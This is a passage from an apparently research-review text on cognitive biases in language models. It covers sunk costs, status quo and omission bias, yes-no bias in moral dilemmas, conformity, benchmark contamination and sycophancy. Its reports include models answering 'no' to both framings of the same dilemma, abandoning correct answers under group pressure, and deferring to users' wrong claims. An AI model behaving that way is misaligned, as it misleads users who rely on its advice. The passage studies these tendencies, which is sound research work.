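Jhang's base-rate scenarios presented the numbers in a clear, structured form. In a smaller follow-up, Jhang put the base rate, hit rate and false alarm rate into eight prose stories and tested some other models. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was still almost exact. Models without reasoning did badly. When they had to give a single estimate, their average errors across several answer scales were 11 points for Gemma 4 26B, 16 for GPT-4o mini, 24 for Nemotron 3.5 Super and 26 for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3's error had been 0.02 points in the structured version.

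The story may not be the only cause, because the structured prompts asked for the answer on the last line, which left room for a calculation above it. Another of Jhang's experiments suggests that writing out the calculation helps. Four models without reasoning had an average error of 5.1 points when they gave one estimate, and 0.8 points when the prompt asked them to do the arithmetic in steps. The kind of steps also matters. A three-line template for updating a probability reduced Nemotron's error on the stories from 24 points to 17 but raised GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25.

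Some of the wrong answers seem to have been copied from the story. When answering on a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen3 repeated one of the story's three percentages in 14 of 32 answers. Only repeating the hit rate would look like the classic human error. Repeating the base rate is the opposite mistake, since it ignores the test result. Jhang's figures don't separate the two.

### Reasoning or textbook knowledge

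The Linda and disease-test problems appear in many textbooks, so a correct answer to either shows little about a model's reasoning. The clearest example is in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, which tested Jev, a model that makes fast decisions without writing out its reasoning. Jev chose the correct answer to the original conjunction problem in all 500 attempts. On an edited version with the same logic, it chose the wrong answer in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%.

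The researchers then wrote 30 more conjunction problems. Jev got 54% of its 15,000 answers wrong. It was always wrong on nine problems and always right on eleven. On two problems, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. A model that understood the rule would not behave like this. The researchers say they haven't shown that Jev memorised the original. Jev answered three adapted trick questions of another kind correctly every time, so new wording doesn't always make it fail.

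The commercial models in Jhang's study did well on sketches and scenarios that nobody had published before, so they can't have been remembering the answers. They could still be recognising the type of problem. Any problem that gives a base rate, a hit rate and a false alarm rate can be solved with the same familiar formula, and the question about a birdwatcher who might drive a truck has the same structure as the Linda problem. The result still matters, because knowing when to apply a formula is a large part of statistical reasoning in people too. But the models may do worse when the type of problem is less obvious.

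*Latent Coherence* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability, using possibilities that the model has to infer from the context. The law says, for example, that

P(late) = P(snow) × P(late if snow) + P(no snow) × P(late if no snow)

If a model puts the chance of snow at 20%, and the chance of a late train at 80% with snow and 10% without, it should put the overall chance of a late train at 24%. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the seven models. The persistent violations were tied to particular questions and were unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning. They were also a sign that an answer was wrong, so a user who doesn't know the correct answer can ask for each probability in such a calculation separately and treat a mismatch as a warning.

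## Sunk costs, the status quo and the preference for inaction

People tend to carry on with what they are already doing. Psychologists divide this tendency into several biases, which language models share to different degrees. Money already spent usually has little effect on models' choices, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models favour the status quo. In moral dilemmas, however, several widely used models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no" regardless of how the question was worded, a tendency that people hardly show.

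### How the three tendencies differ

The sunk cost effect, which Many Labs 1 tested with the football ticket, depends on money already spent. Escalation of commitment is the related habit of putting more money into a failing project. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, participants played a financial executive who gave $10 million in research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how that division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Participants were most likely to escalate when they had made the first investment themselves and it had turned out badly.

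Status quo bias is a preference for the present arrangement just because it is already in place, whether or not anyone has spent anything on it. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found it in 486 students who made choices about budgets, investments and jobs, according to *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025).

Omission bias means judging harm caused by action as worse than equal harm caused by inaction. A parent shows it by refusing a vaccine that might hurt their child, even though the disease poses a greater risk. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that this reluctance grew when the vaccine's risk was ambiguous.

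Doing nothing usually preserves the status quo, so omission bias and status quo bias are easy to confuse. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates them with an example. A driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In one version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if the driver says to. In the other, the friend is about to kill it and will stop only if the driver objects. Someone who prefers the status quo will leave the deer alone in the first version and stop the friend in the second. Someone reluctant to act will do nothing in either version, so the friend will kill the deer only in the second.

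### Money already spent

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran Staw's task 2,000 times with OpenAI's o4-mini. After a bad result, the model gave the original division an average of $4.65 million of the new $20 million if it had made the first investment itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After a good result it gave about $14 million in both cases.

The gap between $14 million and $5 million shows only that the model gave more money to the division with better results. The comparison between $4.65 million and $5.18 million tests for escalation, and that difference is in the opposite direction from Staw's result. Responsibility may not be the only cause, because when the model had made the first investment, the prompt also included a warning that senior management was watching and that the model's job depended on sound judgment.

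In a second experiment, the model advised a vice-president and never endorsed reinvesting in the same division after bad results. This is limited evidence that the model resists sunk costs, because it rarely endorsed either plan. It endorsed moving the money to the other division in only 12.6% of cases, and it endorsed reinvestment after good results in only 5.6%.

Barkett and colleagues did find escalation in two other set-ups. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy had the final say and the other only advised. These figures need checking, because the results table repeats them as the average share of money given to one division (0.992 and 0.462) but lists the overall average as 0.487, which is impossible with groups of nearly equal size.

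In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the experiment had no control version without these pressures, and the stock options gave the character a financial reason to support the division. The model was also told to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, which nearly names the bias. So the result shows that a model can play a character who escalates commitment, but it is little evidence of whether the model would do so unprompted.

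Other studies also found little sign of the bias. Kraishan measured an average escalation score of −0.07 across seven models. All seven leaned in the opposite direction from humans, but with only five items the result wasn't statistically reliable. Neuroscience News reports a 2025 study in which ChatGPT showed human-like biases in nearly half of the situations tested but did not commit the sunk cost fallacy.

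One possible reason is that textbooks agree that you should ignore what you have already spent. A model could have learned that rule the way it learned Bayes' rule. The studies mostly use business cases, where the rule is most familiar, so they don't show what a model would do after putting its own effort into a long task.

### The status quo

Studies disagree on whether models prefer the status quo. Jhang notes that experiments by John Horton and colleagues in 2023 found that they did, but the models tested by Malberg and colleagues preferred change on average.

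Jhang suspects that the prompts are partly to blame, because they often combine several cues. Calling an option "the current plan" labels it as the status quo. The option may also be the default, which takes effect if nobody chooses. And the reader may infer that somebody picked it for a good reason, and so treat it as a kind of advice. A model that responded only to this implied advice would seem to have a status quo bias.

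Jhang therefore tested the three separately, using 32 new everyday decisions between two options. The models estimated the probability that one of the options was better for the person in the story. In some versions the prompt described one option as the status quo, and in others as a prefilled default, and it said explicitly that the choice of option was random. In a third set, an independent adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances recommended one of the options. Switching cost nothing. The effect of each cue is

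effect = estimate when the cue favours an option − estimate when it favours the other option

If a model gave an option a 54% chance of being better when that option was the status quo, and a 50% chance when the alternative was the status quo, the status quo effect would be 4 percentage points.

None of the preregistered tests confirmed an effect of the label or the default, but the adviser's recommendation had a large effect in every model. As Jhang says, this doesn't prove that the label and default have no influence. The models were also judging what would be best for someone else rather than choosing. Still, the results fit the idea that models respond to what a status quo implies about the options. As with anchors, an openly random cue gives them less information.

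The same idea might help explain Malberg and colleagues' result, though nobody has tested this. A manager who asks for help choosing between the current plan and an alternative may seem dissatisfied with the current plan, and a model that responded to this would be more likely to recommend the alternative.

Instructions also affect how strongly models show status quo bias. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), people using a chatbot preferred whichever option it presented as the status quo. GPT models reproduced this pattern closely when told to act like humans and exaggerated it when told to act with biases. This shows that models have learned about the bias, which is different from being biased.

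### Inaction and "no" in moral dilemmas

The strongest evidence that models amplify a human bias comes from moral dilemmas. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same questions, which most studies of amplification do not do. They asked the models either to answer as a person would or to give a person advice.

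In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought, and the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13, which included assisted suicide and whistleblowing, set costs and benefits against moral rules, and the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. This held whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so the models weren't simply following rules (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

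The second study, with 474 new participants, found the same omission bias and also a bias towards answering "no". Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, and most of the models leaned towards "no" under either wording. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Such a model answers "no" both to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?"

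The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Both biases appeared again. 404 Media reports that the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. It also reports that on questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate that does a lot of good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

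Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the two biases came from. The version with only pretraining showed neither bias, while the version post-trained as a chatbot showed both strongly. The third version, Centaur, was instead trained further on data from psychology experiments, and it also showed neither. So the biases apparently come from training a model to be a good chatbot, not from further training in general.

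Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour. Someone rating one answer at a time may well prefer the cautious one, and can't notice the contradiction because they never see the answer to the reworded question. But the comparison between the pretrained model and the chatbot involves only one family of models. A pretrained model may also answer such questions erratically, which would hide a bias, so finding no bias in it is less informative than finding one in the chatbot.

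### Tests on other and newer models

Lee and colleagues built a larger set of paired dilemmas like the one about the deer. They had a language model answer 680 ambiguous moral scenarios from five philosophical perspectives, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. They kept 218 in which at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Eight models without any assigned perspective then answered both versions of each dilemma.

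A model that answers at random would choose inaction in both versions 25% of the time, and action in both versions equally often. The difference between the two rates therefore measures a lean towards inaction better than the first rate alone.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | +54.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | +25.2 |
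| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | +44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | +6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | +19.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | +15.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | +42.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16.4 |

Within each model family, larger models leaned less towards inaction, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action. Asking models to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle first, made double inaction less common on average but double action more common. Asking them to argue against their first answer made double inaction more common.

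These figures may overstate omission bias, because inaction is always the "no" answer. Adding two reworded questions to the deer example shows the problem.

| Question | Answer if the model wants the deer killed | Answer if it prefers inaction | Answer if it tends to say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend waiting: will you tell them to go ahead? | Yes | No | No |
| Friend waiting: will you leave the deer as it is? | No | Yes | No |
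| Friend about to act: will you stop them? | No | No | No |
| Friend about to act: will you let them go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

Lee and colleagues ask only the first and third questions, to which a preference for inaction and a habit of saying "no" would produce the same answers. Telling the two apart would require all four questions.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined the yes–no bias itself in ten more recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million calls. Each dilemma offers two courses of action, and the measure is

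d = P(model endorses a course when "yes" endorses it) − P(model endorses it when "no" does)

A consistent model has a d of 0. If a model answered "no" 95% of the time, both when asked whether it approved of a course and when asked whether it opposed it, it would endorse the course 5% of the time under the first wording and 95% under the second, so d would be −0.90.

The answer "no" is a word, but it also has a position in the list of options, and a model might be drawn to either. Huang separated the two by reversing the printed order:

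d with "yes" first = word effect + position effect

d with "no" first = word effect − position effect

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91 with "yes" printed first. A preference for the word "no" contributed −0.70, and a preference for the last option contributed −0.21. With "no" first, the bias would be −0.49. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that models' moral judgments changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

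Some newer models tended instead to affirm whatever the question proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a d of only −0.08, not reliably different from zero, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, its pull towards affirming was strong (+0.42). It tended to approve of a course when asked if it approved, and to oppose the same course when asked if it opposed. Claude Sonnet 5 did this too, though less strongly. The lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found is therefore not a general trait of language models. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed some effect of the answer format. With so many estimates, a few of the smaller effects could be due to chance, but those described here are too large for that.

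Neither Lee and colleagues nor Huang compared models' omission bias with people's, so it is unclear whether current models still amplify the human bias.

### Whether inaction is a defensible caution

A preference for inaction isn't necessarily an error in an assistant. A model that gives advice has only the user's account, which it can't check and may have misinterpreted, so it could reasonably recommend intervening only when the case for it is clear.

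A little algebra shows that this policy is consistent. Let v be how much better the adviser thinks it would be for the deer to die than to live, and let c be the extra margin it requires before recommending any action. The adviser then says

"tell your friend to go ahead" if v > c

"stop your friend" if −v > c

and recommends inaction in both versions whenever v lies between −c and c. With a margin of 10 and a v of 6, on some arbitrary scale, it would let the deer live in the first version and die in the second without contradicting itself. This policy predicts that double inaction will be most common when the options are close. Lee and colleagues' data fit this prediction. Double inaction averaged about 30% in the scenarios on which the philosophical perspectives disagreed, and about 12% in the scenarios they left out. But no margin above zero can produce action in both versions, so caution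 can't explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers.

The default may also carry information. Lee and colleagues worry about a model that advises letting a scheduled operation go ahead but advises against arranging the same operation if it isn't scheduled. Someone with medical training has usually decided to schedule an operation, and that is a reason to let it proceed. The advice is harder to defend if the patient's condition, the risks and the benefits are stated and are the same in both cases. One could test whether the implied information matters by saying that the default was set at random, as Jhang did for the status quo. If models still preferred inaction, what the default implied could not be the reason.

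Caution can also cause harm, for example when a patient needs an operation and nobody arranges it. Cheung and colleagues' results imply that the models favored acting only when its advantage over doing nothing was larger than people require. That could be right for an adviser who has read only one paragraph about the situation. But if the larger margin is a by-product of ratings, as their comparison of Llama versions suggests, nobody set it by weighing the harm that inaction can cause.

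The yes–no bias is much harder to defend. "Do you leave the meeting?" and "Do you stay in the meeting?" are about the same choice in the same situation, so an adviser can't sensibly answer "no" to both, whatever margin it requires. Two "no" answers can make sense for questions about approval, since a person may neither approve of something nor oppose it, but a person on a call has to either stay or leave. Neutrality also doesn't explain why the order of the printed options should affect the answer.

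Huang found that the bias was largest in dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, and disappeared where it had a firm view. People are most likely to ask for advice about close decisions, so the wording may matter most in the cases where they rely on the answer. (Maier points out that nobody has yet shown how far the biased advice changes what users do.)

Avoiding the yes–no format seems to help. Huang had models write open-ended answers about what they would do, and had two other models classify those answers. The models chose a course of action in 97.5% of their answers, and the two classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time. The classified answers also correlated with the models' separate ratings of how acceptable each course was, with a typical correlation of 0.87.

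## Conformity, and models that recognise a famous experiment

People sometimes go along with a group that is plainly wrong. Language models seldom do so on easy questions, but one model did in 83% of trials when the prompt named the famous experiment that showed this effect in people. A model that reproduces a human result may therefore be imitating an experiment described in its training data rather than showing a bias of its own. Current models are much easier to sway when a group or a user suggests a plausible answer.

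### Asch's line experiment

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. The answer was obvious. But the other people in the room were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant spoke. Participants went along with them on about a third of those 12 trials.

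*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that the error rate rose with the size of the group, from 2.8% against one opponent to 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, and that larger groups had no stronger effect. One ally who gave the right answer cut the rate from about 32% to 5.5%. In *Scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments*, Dolan (2023) describes a modern replication in which group pressure also influenced the political opinions people expressed.

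In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated two reasons for following a group. People may treat the group's answer as evidence about the truth, which is informational influence, or they may want to fit in, which is normative influence. Asch's lines were so easy to compare that his participants hardly needed the group's answers as evidence, so researchers usually attribute his result to normative influence.

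### What happens when the prompt names the experiment

Bose's PsyAgentBench, released in August 2026, tests whether a model behaves differently when it recognises the experiment. The prompt either names the experiment ("a replication of the Asch conformity experiment", for instance) or presents the same task as routine work. The material is either the textbook version or an invented version with the same structure, such as strings of symbols to match instead of lines. The prompt also includes a sentence describing the model as warm and cooperative, a sentence describing it as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, or no personality description, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions.

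Bose ran 41,904 trials across seven experiments but left two out of the main results because they did not work as tests of a model. Of the remaining five, Bose ran the Asch test on three models and the other four only on gpt-oss-120B. The table shows gpt-oss-120B's results when the prompt had no personality sentence, next to the human figures Bose chose for comparison.

| Experiment and measure | Material | Not named | Named | People |
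|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share of trials) | Textbook | 0% | 83.3% | 37% |
| | Invented | 0% | 39.2% | |
| Anchoring (index) | General knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| | Invented | 0.95 | 1.01 | |
| Framing (gap in points) | Textbook | 2 | 62 | 50 |
| | Invented | 2 | 79 | |
| Sunk cost (gap in points) | Textbook | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| | Invented | 0 | 0 | |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it often stated the correct answer before overriding it to follow the group, so it had not misjudged the lines in those trials. Two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials in all four of these conditions. With the agreeable personality, the larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, conformed in 46.2% of the named textbook trials but only 3.8% of the named trials with invented material. The disagreeable personality eliminated conformity in all three models.

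In contrast, naming the experiment had almost no effect on anchoring, which depended heavily on what the model knew. The model ignored the anchor on general-knowledge questions and practically copied it when the quantity was invented. This fits Owusu and Feldman's finding that confident models resist anchors. Copying the anchor may also be reasonable when it is the only number available.

The framing effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and it was larger on the invented scenario. The disagreeable personality reversed it, to −32 points on the textbook scenario and −46 on the invented one. With only one scenario of each kind, the difference between them may not be general. Sunk costs had no effect under any condition, but the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was cheaper, which made the sensible choice easy to see.

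The fifth experiment tested favouritism towards one's own group when the groups are arbitrary. When given no personality, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in 14 to 24% of the textbook trials. Giving it either personality reduced refusals to below 5% in every condition. Bose treats the refusals as the main finding, since any measure of favouritism covers only the trials in which the model divided the points.

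A prompt that names a "conformity experiment" also hints at what the participant should do, and a sentence about being comfortable disagreeing is close to an instruction to disagree. So in some of these effects, the model may simply be obeying the prompt. Bose suggests giving the experiment the wrong name, for example by calling the line task an anchoring study. If the model still conformed, the name "Asch" would not be the cause.

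### Three explanations for a match with people

If a model gives the same result as Asch's participants, it may have a general tendency to follow groups, which would also appear in ordinary use. Alternatively, it may have recognised the experiment and be playing the part of a participant, or it may be repeating published results from its training data (contamination).

Bose's design can separate these explanations because they predict effects in different conditions.

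| Explanation | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing tendency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acting out a script | Only if recognised | Yes | Only if recognised | Yes |
| Recall of published results | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |

The most informative condition is invented material without the name. If an effect appears there, the model can't be reciting a published figure and is unlikely to be following a script. Of the results above, only anchoring on invented quantities passes this test. Conformity and framing in gpt-oss-120B look like scripts, since they depended on the name but survived the change of material. Llama 3.3 70B's conformity looks more like recall, because it nearly vanished when the material changed. (The symbols were also harder for the Llama models than the lines, so difficulty may have contributed.)

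A model may recognise an experiment even when the prompt doesn't name it. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave five models the instructions from 34 published simulations of social behaviour and asked what each simulation was for. The models were right in 47.6% of cases, and all five identified the purpose of a well-known conformity benchmark. When the researchers repeated five of the experiments under stricter conditions, the reported effects often vanished or reversed.

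But a model that can identify an experiment when asked may not think of it otherwise, or may recognise it and still answer normally. Asch's task is very famous, yet gpt-oss-120B conformed on the textbook version only when the prompt named the experiment.

Rewording questions is another way to test for recall. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded questions slightly, in ways that greatly changed their meaning. Models' answers then differed notably from people's, even for Centaur, the model trained on data from psychology experiments. Recall would explain this, since a model that relied on a familiar text would react too little to a small change in it. But models could also have answered this way because they misunderstood the new questions.

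### Models as stand-ins for human participants

Some social scientists hope to use models in place of human participants, at least for pilot studies. In the largest test, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects and 46 to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. They did worse on experiments about race, gender and ethics. Effects in the models were two to three times as large as in people.

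These replication rates are less impressive than they look, because the models also produced significant results in 68 to 83% of the cases where the human study had found nothing. Suppose a researcher runs an experiment on a model first and gets a significant result. By Bayes' rule, this should multiply the odds that people show an effect by

P(model shows an effect | people do) / P(model shows an effect | people do not)

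With these figures, the ratio lies between 0.73/0.83 = 0.88 and 0.81/0.68 = 1.19. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's result gave no information about whether the effect exists in people. A model that shows an effect in almost every study is a poor guide to which effects are real, though the models may still be useful for predicting an effect's direction, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects.

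The large effect sizes also need careful interpretation, because a single model's answers usually vary less than a crowd's, which inflates Cohen's d. If a treatment moves the average answer by half a point, d is 0.5 for people whose answers have a standard deviation of one point, but 2.5 for a model whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.2. The treatment moved both equally far, so the larger d doesn't show that the model amplifies the bias. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect less noisy data.

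Answers can also vary too little to analyse. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2 on GPT-3.5. In six of them, the model gave practically the same answer every time, even to questions about politics and moral philosophy. Of the other eight, three matched the human replication. The uniform answers could also depend on the order of the options. GPT-3.5 called itself a conservative 99.6% of the time, but a liberal 99.3% of the time when the researchers reversed the order.

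Bose set aside a test of false consensus for a similar reason. The model had to estimate how many others shared its preference, but the others were repeated runs of the same model, which mostly agreed with one another. The model's more moderate estimates therefore looked like underestimates, the opposite of the human bias.

Later replications give mixed results. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested models on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, nine of which had replicated in people. Llama 3 8B produced none of the effects that had failed to replicate at three of the four temperatures tested, and one at the fourth, but it never produced more than half of those that had replicated. GPT-4o's scores imply that at temperature 1 it produced three of the four failed effects that the researchers could test. The researchers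 counted uniform answers as showing no effect, so a model could match a failed replication simply because its answers didn't vary. At low temperatures some effect sizes (d) exceeded 4 and one reached 21.6, while none in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2.

In a pilot study, *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier found that models' results matched those of Many Labs 2 in only 7.7% of studies. Giving the models varied invented identities raised this to 37.5%. For effects that had failed to replicate in people, the models matched the human results in 14.3% of cases with identities and in none without them. The results for large models are more encouraging in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, a 2025 study of nine laboratory experiments on business operations. Qwen 72B replicated seven of them, while Qwen 7B failed to replicate six.

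Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on 12 classic studies, including experiments on anchoring, framing and false consensus, in *HumanStudy-Bench*. Their main score is the probability that people and the model agree about whether an effect exists. In its simplest form it is

agreement = π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

where π_h and π_a are the probabilities, given the data, that the effect exists in people and in the model. They chose effects that replicate well in people, so π_h is close to 1 and the score is close to π_a. The average was 0.397 and the best was 0.53. Models tended either to reproduce an effect closely or to miss it almost completely.

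The models recognised most of these studies but failed to reproduce many of the results, so contamination doesn't guarantee a match with people. A model may be able to report that Asch's participants conformed a third of the time, but it is given one trial at a time and can't easily make a third of its answers wrong. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* adds that even matching answers would not show that people and models reach them in the same way.

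### Following a group and agreeing with the user

Conformity means going along with a group, and sycophancy means agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. Both are stronger in current models than the zeros Bose reported suggest, but their strength depends heavily on the question and the model.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, fill in a missing word in ten sentences, 100 times each. They then offered each model a choice of words, either on its own or after showing it the choices of up to ten invented participants. The measure is

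shift = share choosing the group's word after seeing the group − share choosing it alone

With ten participants, the average shift was 49 points when the group chose a word that the model itself sometimes used, and 30 points for a new word with nearly the same meaning. The shift was zero for a word with a very different meaning, which is the closest equivalent to Asch's plainly wrong lines. The larger shifts are hard to call errors, because other people's choices are a reasonable way to decide between two words that fit a sentence about equally well.

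*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on questions with one correct answer. After a model answered a question correctly, it was asked again and shown the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when they reasoned first, compared with 32% in Asch's experiments with people. They conformed more on subjects they found difficult. A single ally made no difference on average, although it nearly eliminated conformity in people.

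Five of the 12 models conformed more often than Asch's participants on a text version of his line task. All five had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the lines were rows of equals signs, which small models often misjudge even without a group. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026) also reports systematic conformity in models given pictures.

Some of this conformity may occur without a group. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small open models a question, then inserted six lines stating the same wrong answer and asked again.

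| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Attributing the lines to people reduced the effect. An experimenter who tested only the version with people would have blamed social pressure for the whole 57.4%. These models have at most 9 billion parameters, so the figures probably overstate how easily the best current models change their answers, but a control without people would be useful for any model.

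Social cues can still matter when there is no right answer. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had models vote on whether to display apples or bananas. Four of six models followed the others more often when the ballot was public than when it was anonymous, and five did so when the vote would affect a later evaluation. That looks like Deutsch and Gerard's normative influence. However, the prompt had assigned the model its preference, and a voter with no real stake in the choice has good reason to please an evaluator.

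Sycophancy varies just as widely. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the opinion implied by the user's prompt. Among current flagship models, scores in ordinary conversation range from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. All 18 models in the study became much more likely to go along with doubtful claims when the prompt was an instruction.

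Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, that much of this conformity has little to do with pleasing the user. They gave four models factual questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. This counts against the idea that the models were seeking approval in the moment. It doesn't rule out that training on human approval created the habit, since a trained habit can persist even when the user won't see the answer.

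Researchers disagree about whether conformity and sycophancy are the same thing. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) presents conformity as "scaled sycophancy", in which a group exerts a stronger form of the pressure that a user does. Soffer and colleagues object that training rewards a model for pleasing the user, not other participants. When they told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue", it followed a wrong majority from its own group in 16.4% of trials, but one from "Group Green" in only 4.2%. A tendency to please the user doesn't explain why an arbitrary label would make a model less agreeable than no label at all. Conformity and sycophancy probably overlap because models give weight to almost any answer asserted in the prompt, but group labels and public votes seem to have separate effects.

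This overlap makes sycophancy hard to remove safely. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, half the suggestions were wrong and half would have corrected a mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from a reliable source, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept good corrections. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a comparison of 23 models in which measures that helped models resist wrong peers generally made them less receptive to correct ones too. A test that contains only wrong suggestions would give the best score to a model that ignores every suggestion.

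## Where a model's biases come from and whether longer reasoning removes them

A language model could learn a bias from the human text in its pretraining data or from the answers that post-training teaches it to prefer. An apparent bias can also come from the form of the prompt and disappear when the question is reworded. The evidence so far suggests that pretraining strongly influences which biases a model is prone to, while post-training makes many of them stronger. Longer reasoning reduces bias on some questions but not in general, and most other remedies work for one kind of bias but fail or backfire for another.

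### Biases before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with later versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example instructions and answers. They tested three biases, including the certainty effect, which is the extra pull of a sure thing. In the control version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, it chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. The treatment version simply multiplies both probabilities by four. If u is the usefulness of a sum of money and u(0) = 0, then

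0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

implies 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000). Anyone who follows expected utility theory therefore goes for the $4,000 in both versions or in neither, but people tend to switch to the sure $3,000.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but its true conclusion makes it look valid. The treatment version uses real words like these, and the control version replaces "diamonds" and "gems" with made-up words. For each bias, the score is the share of treatment answers that pick a target option minus the share of control answers that do.

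| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3, after instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3, after human feedback as well | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, after instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
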